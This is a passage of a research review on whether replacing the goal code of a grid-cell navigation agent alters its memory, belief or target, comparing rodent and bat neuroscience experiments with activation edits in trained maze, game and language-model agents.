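Millikan's description fits the known facts best, because it does not assume that the agent separates where the goal is from where to go, a distinction its training never required. On this view, replacing one pattern changed both where the agent represented the goal as being and where it was directed to go. This is a judgement about the simplest description rather than an experimental finding, and it would have to change if the agent turned out to use the two contents separately.

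### Belief and desire in animal learning

Psychologists meet a similar problem when a rat presses a lever for food. The rat may press because it expects food and wants it, or because pressing has become a habit. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, examine how states such as hunger and thirst control such behaviour. Under the criteria associated with their work, an action is goal-directed only if it depends on knowledge that it leads to the outcome (the belief criterion) and on the outcome's current value (the desire criterion).

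*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a standard experiment for each criterion. To test for the belief, experimenters start giving the animal food whether or not it presses the lever. If it then presses less, its earlier pressing depended on the link between the action and the food. To test for the desire, they train the animal to get two foods by two different actions, then reduce the value of one food, for example by letting the animal eat its fill of it. An animal acting for the sake of the outcome should then prefer the action that produces the other food.

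Both experiments could be adapted to the grid cell agent. For the belief criterion, the researchers could give it ten points at random moments, wherever it was, and nothing for reaching the goal. An agent that returned to the goal because doing so earned points should gradually stop. For the desire criterion, they could make reaching the goal worthless or penalize it.

The agent's design gives some reason to expect it to fail both tests. It has no hunger and no separate quantity that sets how much it values a reward. Once its weights are frozen, reward can no longer change its behaviour through training. The policy network still receives the latest reward, and its recurrent activity could in principle change when the goal stops giving reward. But reaching the goal always earned ten points in training, so the network never practised responding to a change in that reward.

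The grid-cell agent returns to the coded place from new starting points and took a shortcut it had never used, so it is flexible about how to get there. Failure would therefore not mean that it was following a fixed habit, like a rat that always turns left, though it might be inflexible about whether to go there at all. By Dickinson and Balleine's criteria, flexible route-finding would not be enough to make its behaviour goal-directed, even though "target" is a natural word for the place it heads towards.

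### Why a path cannot decide

Suppose an agent chooses between the substituted place and the old goal by multiplying its confidence that each place has a reward by how large it expects that reward to be. The edit could affect either quantity.

| What the edit changed | Place | Belief that it will pay | Reward if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Substituted place | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
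| Belief | Old goal | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Reward | Substituted place | 0.5 | 18 | 9 |
| Reward | Old goal | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

In the first case, the agent has become almost certain that the goal is at the substituted place. In the second, it is undecided about where the goal is but expects a much larger reward at the substituted place. The agent makes the same choice in both cases because probability multiplied by reward gives the same products. The same is true for any probability p between 0 and 1 that the reward is at the substituted place, with 1 − p for the old goal, since rewards of 9/p and 1/(1 − p) always give products of 9 and 1. Choices alone do not reveal beliefs if the value of a reward can depend on which possibility is true, which decision theorists call the problem of state-dependent utility.

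Every goal in the agent's training was worth ten points, which makes the case with unequal rewards less plausible. But this argument assumes that the agent estimates probability and reward separately. The policy network could have learned to map pairs of codes directly to movements, in which case neither column of numbers would correspond to anything inside it.

A path can also leave it unclear whether the edit changed the agent's destination or its estimate of its own position. On the 250-centimetre track used earlier, changing the goal code from 170 to 30 makes an agent at 100 turn back and travel 70 centimetres. The agent should do the same if its goal code still represents 170 but the code for its current position represents 240, since 170 − 240 is also −70.

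If the error in the current code stays constant, the two agents also end up in the same place. An agent whose current code always reads 140 centimetres too high will keep going back until the code reads 170, when it is actually at 30. Both agents therefore turn round at 100 and stop or circle at 30, one because its destination has changed and the other because it is mistaken about where it is. If the current code were instead stuck at 240, the apparent displacement would remain −70 however far the agent went, so it would carry on to the end of the track.

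This equivalence would not hold in a real agent, for several reasons. The vision module's occasional corrections would tend to remove a false shift in the current code. To keep the shift constant, the experimenter would have to change the copy of the current code that reaches the policy network at every step. The policy network also receives its own image features, which would conflict with the shifted code. A current code of 240 would place the agent 10 centimetres from the end wall, but its camera would show the wall 150 centimetres away. The code might also contain active border units although no wall was nearby. Changing the goal code does not create a conflict between the current code and what the agent sees.

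Walls also limit where the equivalence can hold. If the agent started at 150 centimetres, adding 140 would give a position of 290, which is beyond the end of the track, and the grid network would not have been trained to produce a code for it. Changing the goal code to 30, however, would work from anywhere on the track.

In the published experiment, editing the goal code could not have directly changed the agent's estimate of its own position, because the grid network never receives that code. We know this from the agent's wiring rather than its path. The wiring doesn't similarly help us tell whether the edit changed a memory, a belief or a target, because all three are interpretations of the same slot, the one that holds the goal code.

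### The published map of value estimates

The value estimate might show whether the agent predicts a reward at the coded place. Banino and colleagues took an agent trained in the smaller version of the maze with doors and mapped its value estimate across one example of the enlarged version. The estimate was higher at places closer to the goal in a straight line, even in the part of the maze beyond the size of the training area.

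This map is a useful baseline because the researchers had not edited the goal code. It also shows that the value estimate is not simply a prediction based on route length, since walls and doors often block the straight path to the goal. Comparing the current code with the goal code could produce such a map. But the goal code matched the goal's actual location, so the map cannot show which of the two the value estimate was following. The goal in these mazes was also a red object, which could have raised the estimate wherever the agent could see it.

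The researchers could repeat the map in the same maze with a substituted goal code. If the highest values moved to the substituted place, the code would influence where the agent predicts reward. If they stayed at the real goal while the agent travelled to the substituted place, the agent would be heading there without predicting reward there, which would be strong evidence that the edit changed the agent's target.

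The arena would need its own baseline, because the substitution used an agent trained there. An accurate value estimate should rise by about ten points over a typical successful trip. If V is the average value just after the agent restarts, the value just before it reaches the goal should be about 10 + V, because the agent is about to collect ten points and restart. This holds whatever the discount on later rewards, as long as the episode is not about to end.

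If the value estimate rose similarly on the way to the substituted place, the agent would be predicting reward there about as strongly as at a real goal. This would not fully settle which reading is right. Being close to the coded place reliably signalled reward throughout training, so even a policy network that used the code purely as an instruction could have learned to raise its value estimate there. The estimate also cannot separate a belief from an expected reward, because it is a single number. In the example with two places, it would be 9 for both agents as they headed for the substituted place.

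### Tests that could separate the readings

Banino and colleagues don't report value estimates under a substituted goal code or any of the other tests in the table, and nobody else appears to have run them on this agent. The table lists the results to expect under each reading, assuming that under the memory and belief readings the agent uses the location to obtain reward.

| Test | Memory reading | Belief reading | Target reading |
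|---|---|---|---|
| Value estimate on the way to the substituted place | Rises if the agent expects the goal to be where it was before | Rises | May stay flat |
| Value estimate after arriving without reward | Falls as the record proves a poor guide | Falls as the agent stops expecting the goal there | Need not change |
| Length of circling | Limited, though the agent may return later | Limited | Lasts while the code is in the slot |
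| Visible goal elsewhere | Agent goes to the visible goal | Agent goes to the visible goal | Agent continues to the coded place |
| Goal that has turned harmful | Agent stays away from the coded place | Agent stays away from the coded place | Agent still approaches |
| Second task using the same code | Can use the code to work out where the goal was | Can use the code for tasks that depend on where the goal is | Can use the code only to approach |

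The researchers would need to measure circling with the real goal removed, comparing runs with a substituted goal code to runs with the genuine one. If the agent circled for equally long in both kinds of run, the substituted code would be working like an ordinary one. Circling until the end of the episode would only weakly support the target reading, because the agent might have a belief it never learned to give up. Training another agent in episodes where the goal sometimes moved without warning would make giving up worthwhile. If that agent left an empty place after a few loops and searched elsewhere, it would be treating the code as information that could be out of date.

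The test with a visible goal would suit an agent trained in the multi-room mazes better than one trained in the arena, where goals were unmarked. The researchers could put a visible red goal on one side and replace the agent's goal code with the code for an empty place on the other. If the agent went to the red goal, the result would be hard to interpret, since it could have learned to approach anything red. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes experiments that make use of the same ambiguity in rats, by moving a visible platform to see whether a rat swims to it or to its old position. If the agent passed the red goal and continued to the empty place, the result would be much more informative, because the agent would be following the code despite seeing the goal elsewhere.

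The researchers could test for a harmful goal by deducting ten points for each arrival instead of awarding them. After one such arrival, the program would save a genuine code for a place that the agent should now avoid. According to Goodman, rats' journeys to a remembered place generally decline when the reward loses its value, while their habitual turns are much less affected. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* found that rats drawn to a signal for sugar kept approaching it after the sugar had lost its value.

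If the grid cell agent kept returning to a harmful goal, its training could fully explain why, since it had never lost points. A fairer test would train an agent on both helpful and harmful goals, letting it find out which kind an episode contains when it first reaches the goal. If this agent learned to return to helpful goals and avoid harmful ones, replacing its goal code with the code for another place should make it approach that place after a reward and avoid it after a loss. The code would then represent a location, and the agent's record of the last outcome would determine whether it approached or avoided that location. That would fit a memory or a belief better than a target, though only in the newly trained agent.

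A second task could also separate the memory reading from the belief reading, which imply similar results in most of the other tests. The goal could move 50 centimetres forward along the track after each arrival, wrapping round to the start when it reaches the end, and the agent could train until it has learned this rule. If the agent last found the goal at 170 centimetres, the goal is now at 220 and the agent should go there, but the saved code would still represent 170.

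If the researchers then replaced the stored code with the code for position 30, this agent should go to 80, whereas an agent that used the stored code directly as its destination would go to 30. The agent that goes to 80 would save the code by the same rule as the original agent, but its policy network would have learned to treat the code as a record of the past and work out the goal's present location from it.

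## What have comparable manipulations in animals shown?

The agent has separate inputs for its present position and its goal, so Banino and colleagues could replace the goal code without changing the code for present position. A brain has no separate goal input, so experimenters have to identify the relevant cells by recording when they fire, and they can usually influence only some of them. The animal experiments closest to the substitution made mice misjudge their position, led mice to associate reward with a place where they had never received one, and disrupted rats' choice of destination. None of these experiments targeted grid cells.

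### Making a mouse misjudge its position

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) trained mice to run on a wheel with their heads fixed while a projector showed a two-metre virtual track. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to stop between 160 and 179 centimetres along it, stay for three seconds and lick at least three times. Licking more than ten times elsewhere or running into the end wall ended the trial. The mice succeeded on 61% of trials before any stimulation.

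The researchers had given cells in the hippocampus one protein that glows when a cell is active and another that makes the cell fire when a laser hits it. In each session they recorded about 600 cells for 15 minutes, of which roughly 140 were place cells. They then chose one group, such as the cells with fields in the reward zone, and stimulated it for a second each time the mouse passed the 105-centimetre mark.

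| Cells stimulated | Sessions (mice) | Licking at the stimulation point | Time spent beyond the reward zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place cells for the reward zone | 12 (8) | Increased | Decreased |
| Place cells for the start of the track | 9 (7) | No increase | Increased |
| Cells without place fields | 10 (6) | No increase | No significant change |
| None | 12 (9) | No increase | No significant change |

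Cells that fire in the reward zone could represent either where the mouse is or where it is going. Stimulating them made the mouse lick where it was, as if it had arrived. If the stimulation had instead made the reward zone the mouse's destination, little should have changed, because the mouse was already on its way there.

Stimulating cells that represent the start of the track made the mice more likely to run past the reward zone. Suppose a mouse at 105 centimetres thought it was at 35, in the middle of the start zone. It would expect the reward zone to begin 125 centimetres ahead, which would actually be at 230, beyond the end of the track. Robinson and colleagues suggest that some mice were relying on path integration, that the stimulation moved their estimate of their position back, and that seeing the track did not fully correct it.

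The equivalent in the agent would be to change the current code. The experiment therefore favours interpreting the stimulated activity as a belief about the mouse's own position. It does not show how the mouse represents the reward zone as a destination.

These results may have explanations other than a shift in the mice's estimate of their position. Cells for the start of the track normally fire while the mouse is running fast and seldom licking, so activating them might have prolonged the running directly. On some trials the mice stopped in the reward zone but failed to lick in time, which would not be expected if their position estimate had simply shifted. Stimulating the reward-zone cells increased licking but did not change the average running speed at that point, so it produced only part of the mice's usual behaviour on reaching the reward zone.

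Very few cells were needed to produce these effects. About 15 reward-zone cells responded in an average session, and differences in their number accounted for about a third of the variation in how much licking increased. More cells without place fields responded, but they had no such effect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation, as it was for the agent.

The substitution replaced all 256 values of the agent's goal code, whereas the laser added activity to a map that was still following the mouse's real position. The stimulation also had lasting effects. Place fields tended to move towards the middle of the track, and the mice licked less in the real reward zone after sessions with reward-zone stimulation. Replacing the goal code could not have reshaped the agent's map in this way, because the agent was frozen.

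### Attaching a reward to a place during sleep

Place cells also fire during sleep, when the hippocampus replays patterns from waking life, so a cell can fire for its place while the mouse is somewhere else. *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells in navigation* (De Lavilléon et al., 2015) used this sleep activity to associate a place with reward without taking the mouse there.

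Researchers chose one place cell in each of five mice and placed an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres whose stimulation is rewarding. While a mouse slept, spikes from the chosen cell triggered rewarding pulses two milliseconds later. The mice received an average of nearly 580 pulses each during an hour-long session.

After waking, the mice spent four to five times as long in the cell's place field as they had before, and they reached it sooner (p = 0.043, which this test gives only if all five mice changed in the same direction). Stimulation that mice did not find rewarding produced no preference. Across seven mice, including two that did not find the stimulation rewarding, the preference was stronger the more rewarding the stimulation was (r = 0.85). However, the experimenters did not randomise the mice or work blind to the conditions, so the result needs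 support from more than five animals.

On the memory reading of the substitution, the agent was in a similar position to the mice. It had visited the substituted place without finding the goal, and the mice had visited the place without ever receiving a reward there. The mice seemed to lose interest, though. They reached the place sooner than before in the first two trials after waking, but not reliably in the third and fourth.

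This fading suggests that the mouse either remembered or expected a reward at the place, rather than being attracted to it without expecting anything. It doesn't show whether the mouse had a false memory of being rewarded there or expected a reward without remembering any event.

De Lavilléon and colleagues argue that the behaviour meets Dickinson and Balleine's criteria for goal-directed action. Their evidence includes the direct journeys, the fading preference and the link with how rewarding each mouse found the stimulation. A stricter test would be to make the stimulation worthless to a mouse after the pairing and see whether the mouse still went to the place.

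The method also changes behaviour differently from the substitution. The pairing presumably altered connections between cells, and the altered connections then affected behaviour after the stimulation had stopped. In the agent, that would be closer to retraining the weights than to replacing a pattern of activity.

### Disrupting the choice of destination

In *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021) looked for a representation of the destination itself. Researchers associate the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain above the eyes, with making choices. Rats ran along a two-metre track with ten water wells, two of which gave water alternately. After at least six correct choices in a row, the water moved to a different pair.

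The researchers recorded from four rats over 18 sessions and trained a decoder to identify wells from the activity. About a second before a rat set off, the activity began to indicate the well it was going to, and continued to throughout the run. It did not indicate the wells the rat passed on the way. When the rat was about to make a mistake, the activity indicated the wrong well as accurately as it did the right one on other trials.

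To test whether this activity affects the choice, Basu and colleagues made orbitofrontal cells in three other rats sensitive to light and disturbed the cells' firing with laser pulses. The rats began to make more errors soon after a 40-second series of pulses started. A six-second series caused more errors when it began as the rat set off than when it began as the rat started licking. Basu and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant but show the error rates only in graphs.

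Performance largely recovered on the next trial, so the rats had not forgotten which wells gave water, which counts against the memory reading. The recordings favour the target reading, because the activity matched where the rat went even when no water was there. But a rat that runs to the wrong well may expect water there, so a belief about the water's location could also explain the match.

The laser pulses are more like silencing units in the agent's goal code than substituting another goal's activity, because they did not send the rats to a well the experimenters chose. A closer equivalent to substitution would be to impose the activity for the eighth well just as the rat set off for the third, and see whether it ran to the eighth.

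Imposing a destination on a rat would be harder than imposing one on the agent, because the rat's destination code changes during the journey and the agent's does not. Individual cells changed their firing as the run progressed, although the patterns for different wells remained distinguishable. Basu and colleagues reproduced much of this change with a simple linear model that started from the activity at the beginning of the run, so imposing the right starting pattern might be enough for the rat's brain to produce the later ones.

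The rat's orbitofrontal cortex also resembles the agent, which uses the same kind of pattern for its own position and for the goal. About 83% of the orbitofrontal cells that distinguished between destinations also distinguished between the wells where the rat was licking.

### Cells that point towards a goal

The agent's policy network contained information about the distance and direction of the goal, and recordings have found similar information in the hippocampus. *Vectorial representation of spatial goals in the hippocampus of bats* (Sarel, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2017) describes recordings from Egyptian fruit bats flying along complex paths to a goal. Some cells responded to the goal's direction and others to its distance. Many of the direction cells responded even when the goal was hidden, which suggests that the bats relied on memory. The study used three bats and a single goal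 in a 5.8 by 4.6 metre room.

Recordings like these are easy to misinterpret. The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* points out that introducing a goal often changes where an animal goes, how fast it moves and which way it faces. A cell that seems to respond to the goal may be responding to one of these changes instead.

Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, reduced this problem with a maze of hexagonal platforms. A rat waited on one platform until two neighbouring ones rose, then chose between them. While waiting, it turned to look in all directions, so the researchers could measure how its cells fired when it faced away from the goal.

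Of 456 place cells recorded in five rats, 142 (31%) fired according to the rat's heading relative to a particular point in or around the maze. These points were scattered widely but, in four rats, were densest near the goal. The cells' combined activity was strongest when the rat faced the goal, and was weaker in that direction before the rat made a wrong choice.

When the researchers moved the goal, the points gathered around its new location. In 64% of the 28 cells that had such a point both before and after the move, the point shifted towards the new goal. The cells' place fields moved only slightly. The same cells therefore combined a fairly stable code for the rat's position with a direction signal that changed with the goal, whereas the agent receives the two separately.

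Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, reanalysed the recordings from this maze and identified 137,651 theta sweeps. The sweeps tended to point towards the remembered goal and, after the goal moved, towards its new location. They also pointed more consistently towards the goal before correct choices than before mistakes. The two studies are not independent, because the data came from the same five rats, but Yu and colleagues also found goal-directed sweeps in recordings from a different task.

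A model reproduced the sweeps using a network that represents position and receives a separate input for the goal's direction. The agent's design is broadly similar. The model shows that a separate goal signal could produce the recorded activity, but not that the brain has such a signal or stores it as a grid pattern.

### Grid fields that move towards rewards

The agent's map does not depend on where the goal is, and the agent stores the goal's location separately. In rats, rewards appear to change the map itself.

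Boccara, Nardin and colleagues (2019), in *The entorhinal cognitive map is attracted to goals*, trained rats to find three hidden food rewards on a round board with 177 wells. The rewarded wells changed every day. Before and after learning, the researchers recorded cells while the rats explored the board without food, and compared where the cells fired.

The data covered 56 grid cells from four rats and 13 daily sessions. According to Boccara and colleagues, 89% of the grid cells had at least some fields that moved towards a rewarded well. The rats spent more time near those wells after learning, which could have biased the maps, so the researchers repeated the analysis with equal amounts of data from each part of the board. They also simulated how the cells would have fired if only the rats' behaviour had changed. Neither check removed the effect. IST Austria's *Grid cells create “treasure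 map” in rat brain* (2019) reports that the fields closest to a reward moved the most.

The next day, before the rats had learned the new locations, grid cells still fired more around the previous day's rewarded wells. Place cells showed no reliable difference. The changes in the grid cells therefore look more like a record of where rewards had been than a code for the rat's current target. The agent's goal code, by contrast, resets to zeros at the start of each episode.

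*Remembered reward locations restructure entorhinal spatial maps*, also from 2019, compared rats foraging freely with rats performing a spatial memory task. The maps in the entorhinal cortex reorganised around a learned reward location, and the rats' position became easier to decode near that location.

The earlier track example shows how both results could occur together. Suppose the goal is at 170 centimetres and a grid cell with a spacing of 50 centimetres has a field at 160. After learning, that field moves to 165, while the cell's more distant fields, at 60 and 110, do not move. The phase that used to correspond to 160 now occurs at 165, so a change of phase that used to take 10 centimetres takes only five, which makes nearby positions easier to tell apart.

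The same shift would disrupt vector navigation. At 165 centimetres, subtracting the phases would put the goal 10 centimetres away instead of five. The two codes would still match at 170, so the rat could find the goal, but it would misjudge the distance on the way. Since the cell's fields would no longer be evenly spaced, the same phase difference would also correspond to different distances in different parts of the track.

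Not every experiment finds that goals distort the map. *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* (2025) reports no clear bias towards the goal zone in neurons of the entorhinal cortex and a neighbouring region. According to the paper, recent models of navigation with grid cells have also largely assumed that firing fields do not gather around goals. The distortion may therefore depend on the task, and it is too early to treat it as a general property of grid cells.

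The hippocampal map also depends partly on reward. *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, another 2025 study, moved the reward along a virtual track without changing what the mice saw. In 11 mice, only about 21% of place cells kept their field at the same location. About 16% changed where they fired even though their fields were more than 50 centimetres from the reward.

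### What it would take to replace a grid-cell goal code

None of the animal experiments described here replaced a grid-cell goal code. To try this, researchers would first have to find out whether rats use such a code and which activity carries it. They might then adapt the targeted stimulation that Robinson and colleagues used in the hippocampus, but they would have to stimulate grid cells from several modules at once to specify a single place.

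If learning moves the grid fields, patterns recorded earlier could also go out of date. In the track example, suppose every module shifted in the same way near the goal. A pattern recorded at 160 centimetres before learning would then correspond to 165 centimetres afterwards, so imposing it as a goal would send the rat five centimetres too far. According to IST Austria, the grid pattern also alternated between the previous day's version and the new one while the rats were learning new reward locations. The effect of an imposed pattern might then depend on which version was active. The agent has neither problem because its coordinates are constant. With rats, the researcher could reduce both problems by waiting until the rat knew the goal well and recording the patterns just before the test.

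The hardest part would be changing the rat's goal without changing its sense of its own position, since the same grid cells might represent both. Timing might help. Theta sweeps start near the animal and extend outwards, so stimulation late in each theta cycle might affect the represented destination more than the position.

The rat's behaviour on the way could show whether the stimulation had changed only its goal. Suppose the rat had also learned to press a lever at an unmarked spot along the route. If the stimulation had shifted its estimate of its own position, it should look for the lever in the wrong place too. If only the goal had changed, it should press the lever at the usual spot and then run on to the new destination.

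## What do similar edits do in other trained agents?

Experimenters working with an artificial network avoid the practical difficulties of stimulating a rat's grid cells, but they still have to know which units to change. Banino and colleagues knew because they had built a separate input for the goal code. Most trained networks have no such input, so researchers who want to redirect a network first have to search its activity for something that tracks the goal.

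### Finding the cheese in a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. At every step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and chooses a move. It has no recurrent memory, so it cannot store where the cheese was earlier. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

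The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly follows the layout of the picture. The researchers looked through them and found 11 whose positive activations moved when the cheese moved. They then ran the network on a second maze and copied the activations of these 11 channels into its run on the first. In 200 mazes, they checked the network's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Copying the activations changed that move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

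The 40% is not a success rate, because the route to the new location may begin with the same move as before, and the mouse often doesn't go to real cheese either. The 11% means that the channels carry something besides the cheese's location.

The researchers also tried changing a single activation out of 32,768. When they set one value in channel 55 to +5.5, the mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. They had tuned the value by hand on one maze. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the way to a target square. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for a weaker edit to all 11 channels. If every move on a ten-step path had those probabilities of being correct, the mouse would reach the target without a wrong step only about 1.3% of the time with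 the single-channel edit and 2.6% with the 11-channel edit.

Targets far from the usual route to the top-right corner were harder to reach. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's location.

### An edited percept

The researchers also built a "cheese vector". They recorded the network's activity with the mouse at its starting square, with and without the cheese in the picture, and took the difference. Then they subtracted this difference from the activity at every square of the maze. At the starting square, the subtraction must reproduce the activity without cheese, but at other squares the activity is different and the subtraction need not do so. Over 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Adding the vector had no effect.

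*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023), an earlier blog post by the same team, offers an explanation. The vector may affect whether the network detects cheese at one location. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, while adding it would change little because the network already detects the cheese. The mouse often ignored the cheese, so if the vector had instead set how strongly the mouse pursued it, adding the vector should have made the mouse pursue it more.

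Two further results support this explanation. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector also often produced the same moves as deleting the cheese from the picture, though the moves differed in a few mazes, so the subtraction only approximately hides the cheese. General disruption is unlikely to explain the effect, because adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent.

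When the swapped channels came from a maze with cheese near the top right, the mouse went to that location. When they came from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the mouse carried on towards the corner, much as it does when real cheese is that far away. The edit seems to have changed where the network registered cheese, while the rest of the network still determined whether the mouse went there. This also fits the belief reading better than the target reading, since a new target should have attracted the mouse wherever the target was.

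The team nevertheless described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation, and a reader of the blog post asked why it wasn't just a belief about where the cheese is. One reply defined the motivation as the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a place, which is normally where the cheese is. By this definition, changing where the network registers cheese is one way to change its motivation. Another reply pointed out that different cheese-tracking channels seem to encourage pursuit under slightly different conditions, which a plain record of location would not explain.

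The reader accepted that editing a belief can redirect behaviour but doubted that this would give reliable control over a more capable agent. An agent that makes complicated plans may respond to the same false belief in many ways. Someone who wrongly believes there is cheese in the kitchen might go there to eat it, throw it away or set a mousetrap. For the maze network, the two descriptions predict almost the same behaviour, because all it learned to do with cheese is approach it.

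### Choosing between several targets

The mouse had only one kind of object to find, but researchers at the University of Cape Town studied a network that had four. It was trained on Heist, a game in which locks force the player to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before reaching a gem. The researchers removed the locks and put the four objects in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze. The agent could now go to any of them directly, but it still took the blue key first in 93% of trials.

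Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go to the green key first in 94% of trials. Subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key first in 52%. The agent could still navigate, although it more often collected nothing at the most extreme settings.

Adding the same amount to every activation gives the network no information about where the green key is, so it cannot work the way substituting a goal code does. The network had to find the key from the picture. The researchers base their explanation on how the activations change during an ordinary game. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. Raising all the activations could therefore make them resemble those from later in the game, after the agent has taken the blue key. This does not explain why lowering them favoured the red key, which the agent normally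 collects last.

On this account, the offset changed something like a belief about how far the game had progressed, which then changed the target. The offset could instead have selected the green key directly. These possibilities were hard to tell apart in training because each stage had its own target. Experimenters could separate them by removing the blue key from the maze and applying the same offset. If the offset moves the agent's apparent stage forward, the agent should skip the green key and go for the red one, but if it selects the green key directly, the agent should still go to the green key.

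A second edit targeted locations. Regions the agent still had to visit showed strongly negative activations, which rose towards zero once it had collected the object there. When the researchers set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, the agent always went to the fourth, although nothing blocked the others. When they then shuffled the objects, the agent avoided the altered arms whatever was in them. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this behaviour.

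Setting a region to zero seems to mark it as finished. The edit could give the agent a false belief that nothing remains to collect there, or remove the region from its possible targets. Either way, it redirects the agent by ruling out a region, whereas replacing the grid cell agent's goal code gave it a specific destination. Most of these results come from one saved version of one small network, so it is uncertain how widely the mechanism applies.

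### Giving one blind agent's memory to another

An agent can also receive a new memory while its target stays the same. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to reach a point in an unfamiliar house. At every step, each agent received the target's coordinates, its own position and its heading. It had to discover the walls by bumping into them, and it could store what it learned about the house only in its recurrent activity.

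The agents reached the target in 95.1% of episodes, but their path efficiency averaged only 62.9%. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, with failures counted as zero. An agent that walks 16 metres when the shortest path is 10 metres scores 62.5%.

After an agent reached its target, the researchers copied its final recurrent activity into a second agent of the same design, called a probe. The probe started from the original starting point with the same target coordinates and achieved 85.0% efficiency. Probes that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, scored 13 points lower. This 13-point gap measures the memory's value better than the 22-point gap between the probe and the first agent, partly because the probes attempted only journeys that the first agent had completed, which by itself raises their average.

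Much of the improvement came from leaving out detours. Of the 216 episodes that the researchers examined by hand, 62% contained at least one loop away from the useful route, and the average loop took 101 steps. The probes also took shortcuts across floor that the first agent had not covered. On journeys where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the probe's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path. That is little more than one forward step of 0.25 metres, so most of these shortcuts probably just cut corners rather than following new routes through the house.

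The memory was equally useful when the researchers sent a probe from the target back to the start, even though the memory came from the outward journey. A fixed list of moves would not have worked in both directions, so the memory must have contained something about the layout of the house. Of all these experiments, this one separates target and map most clearly, because the researchers could change either one and keep the other. The result is consistent with the transplant supplying a memory of the layout, or a belief about it, and gives no reason to think that the transplant set the target.

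The memory transplant differs from the substitution in the grid cell agent because the researchers trained the probes on transplanted memories, so each probe could learn to read them. Like a successful decoder, a successful probe shows that the memory contains useful information about the house, but not how the first agent would have responded if someone had replaced its own memory halfway through a journey.

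### Making another place resemble the goal

In the grid cell agent, Banino and colleagues changed the goal code to match another place. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, did the reverse, changing another place's code to match the goal. Their agent learns to reach a single goal without receiving any reward. Training gives each place s a code ψ(s), a list of numbers scaled to length one, and the goal g has a code ψ(g) of the same kind. The similarity between a place and the goal is the product

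ψ(s) · ψ(g)

which is 1 for identical codes, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Bastankhah and colleagues proved that, under an assumption about what training achieves, the agent acts as if this similarity were its reward.

Before the agent finds the goal, training makes places on unsuccessful paths less similar to the goal, which pushes the agent to look elsewhere. Once it has found the goal, places on the successful path become more similar to it. The researchers tested whether the agent follows similarity by moving its starting point closer to the goal partway through training. The agent went to the nearest region with a code similar to the goal's, even when it could have reached the goal by a shorter path.

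They then gave a patch of floor in one room of a four-room maze the same code as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often and frequently detoured to the patch on its way to the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite code, the agent avoided the room and found other routes, both during training and afterwards. Some of the effect may therefore come from learning with the edit in place, whereas the grid cell agent's weights were frozen.

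A small example shows why the agent might visit both the patch and the goal. Suppose the goal's code is (1, 0), place A's is (0.6, 0.8) and place B's is (0, 1). An experimenter can make B match the goal perfectly by changing either B's code or the goal's.

| Place | Similarity before | B's code changed to (1, 0) | Goal code changed to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real goal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
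| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Changing either B's code or the goal code makes B attractive, but only changing the goal code removes the attraction of the real goal. The grid cell agent's policy network learned its own way of comparing codes, which may not be a simple product, but the agent went directly to the substituted place, as we would expect from the last column.

Bastankhah and colleagues suggest that similarity can represent the agent's belief about where the goal is. The agent also treats similarity as a reward, so the same number makes it go there. We therefore cannot tell from their edits whether they changed where the agent believes the goal is or which location it is trying to reach.

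### When the goal is a letter in a prompt

A language model can also act as a navigation agent, with the goal written in its instructions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They prompted it with a text grid, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for walls, and told it to reach G in as few steps as possible. The model wrote out some reasoning and then chose a move.

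The researchers trained decoders to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. On grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, the decoded positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares from the true ones. An average of 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. This suggests that the model had an imprecise belief about the layout, but the evidence is only correlational.

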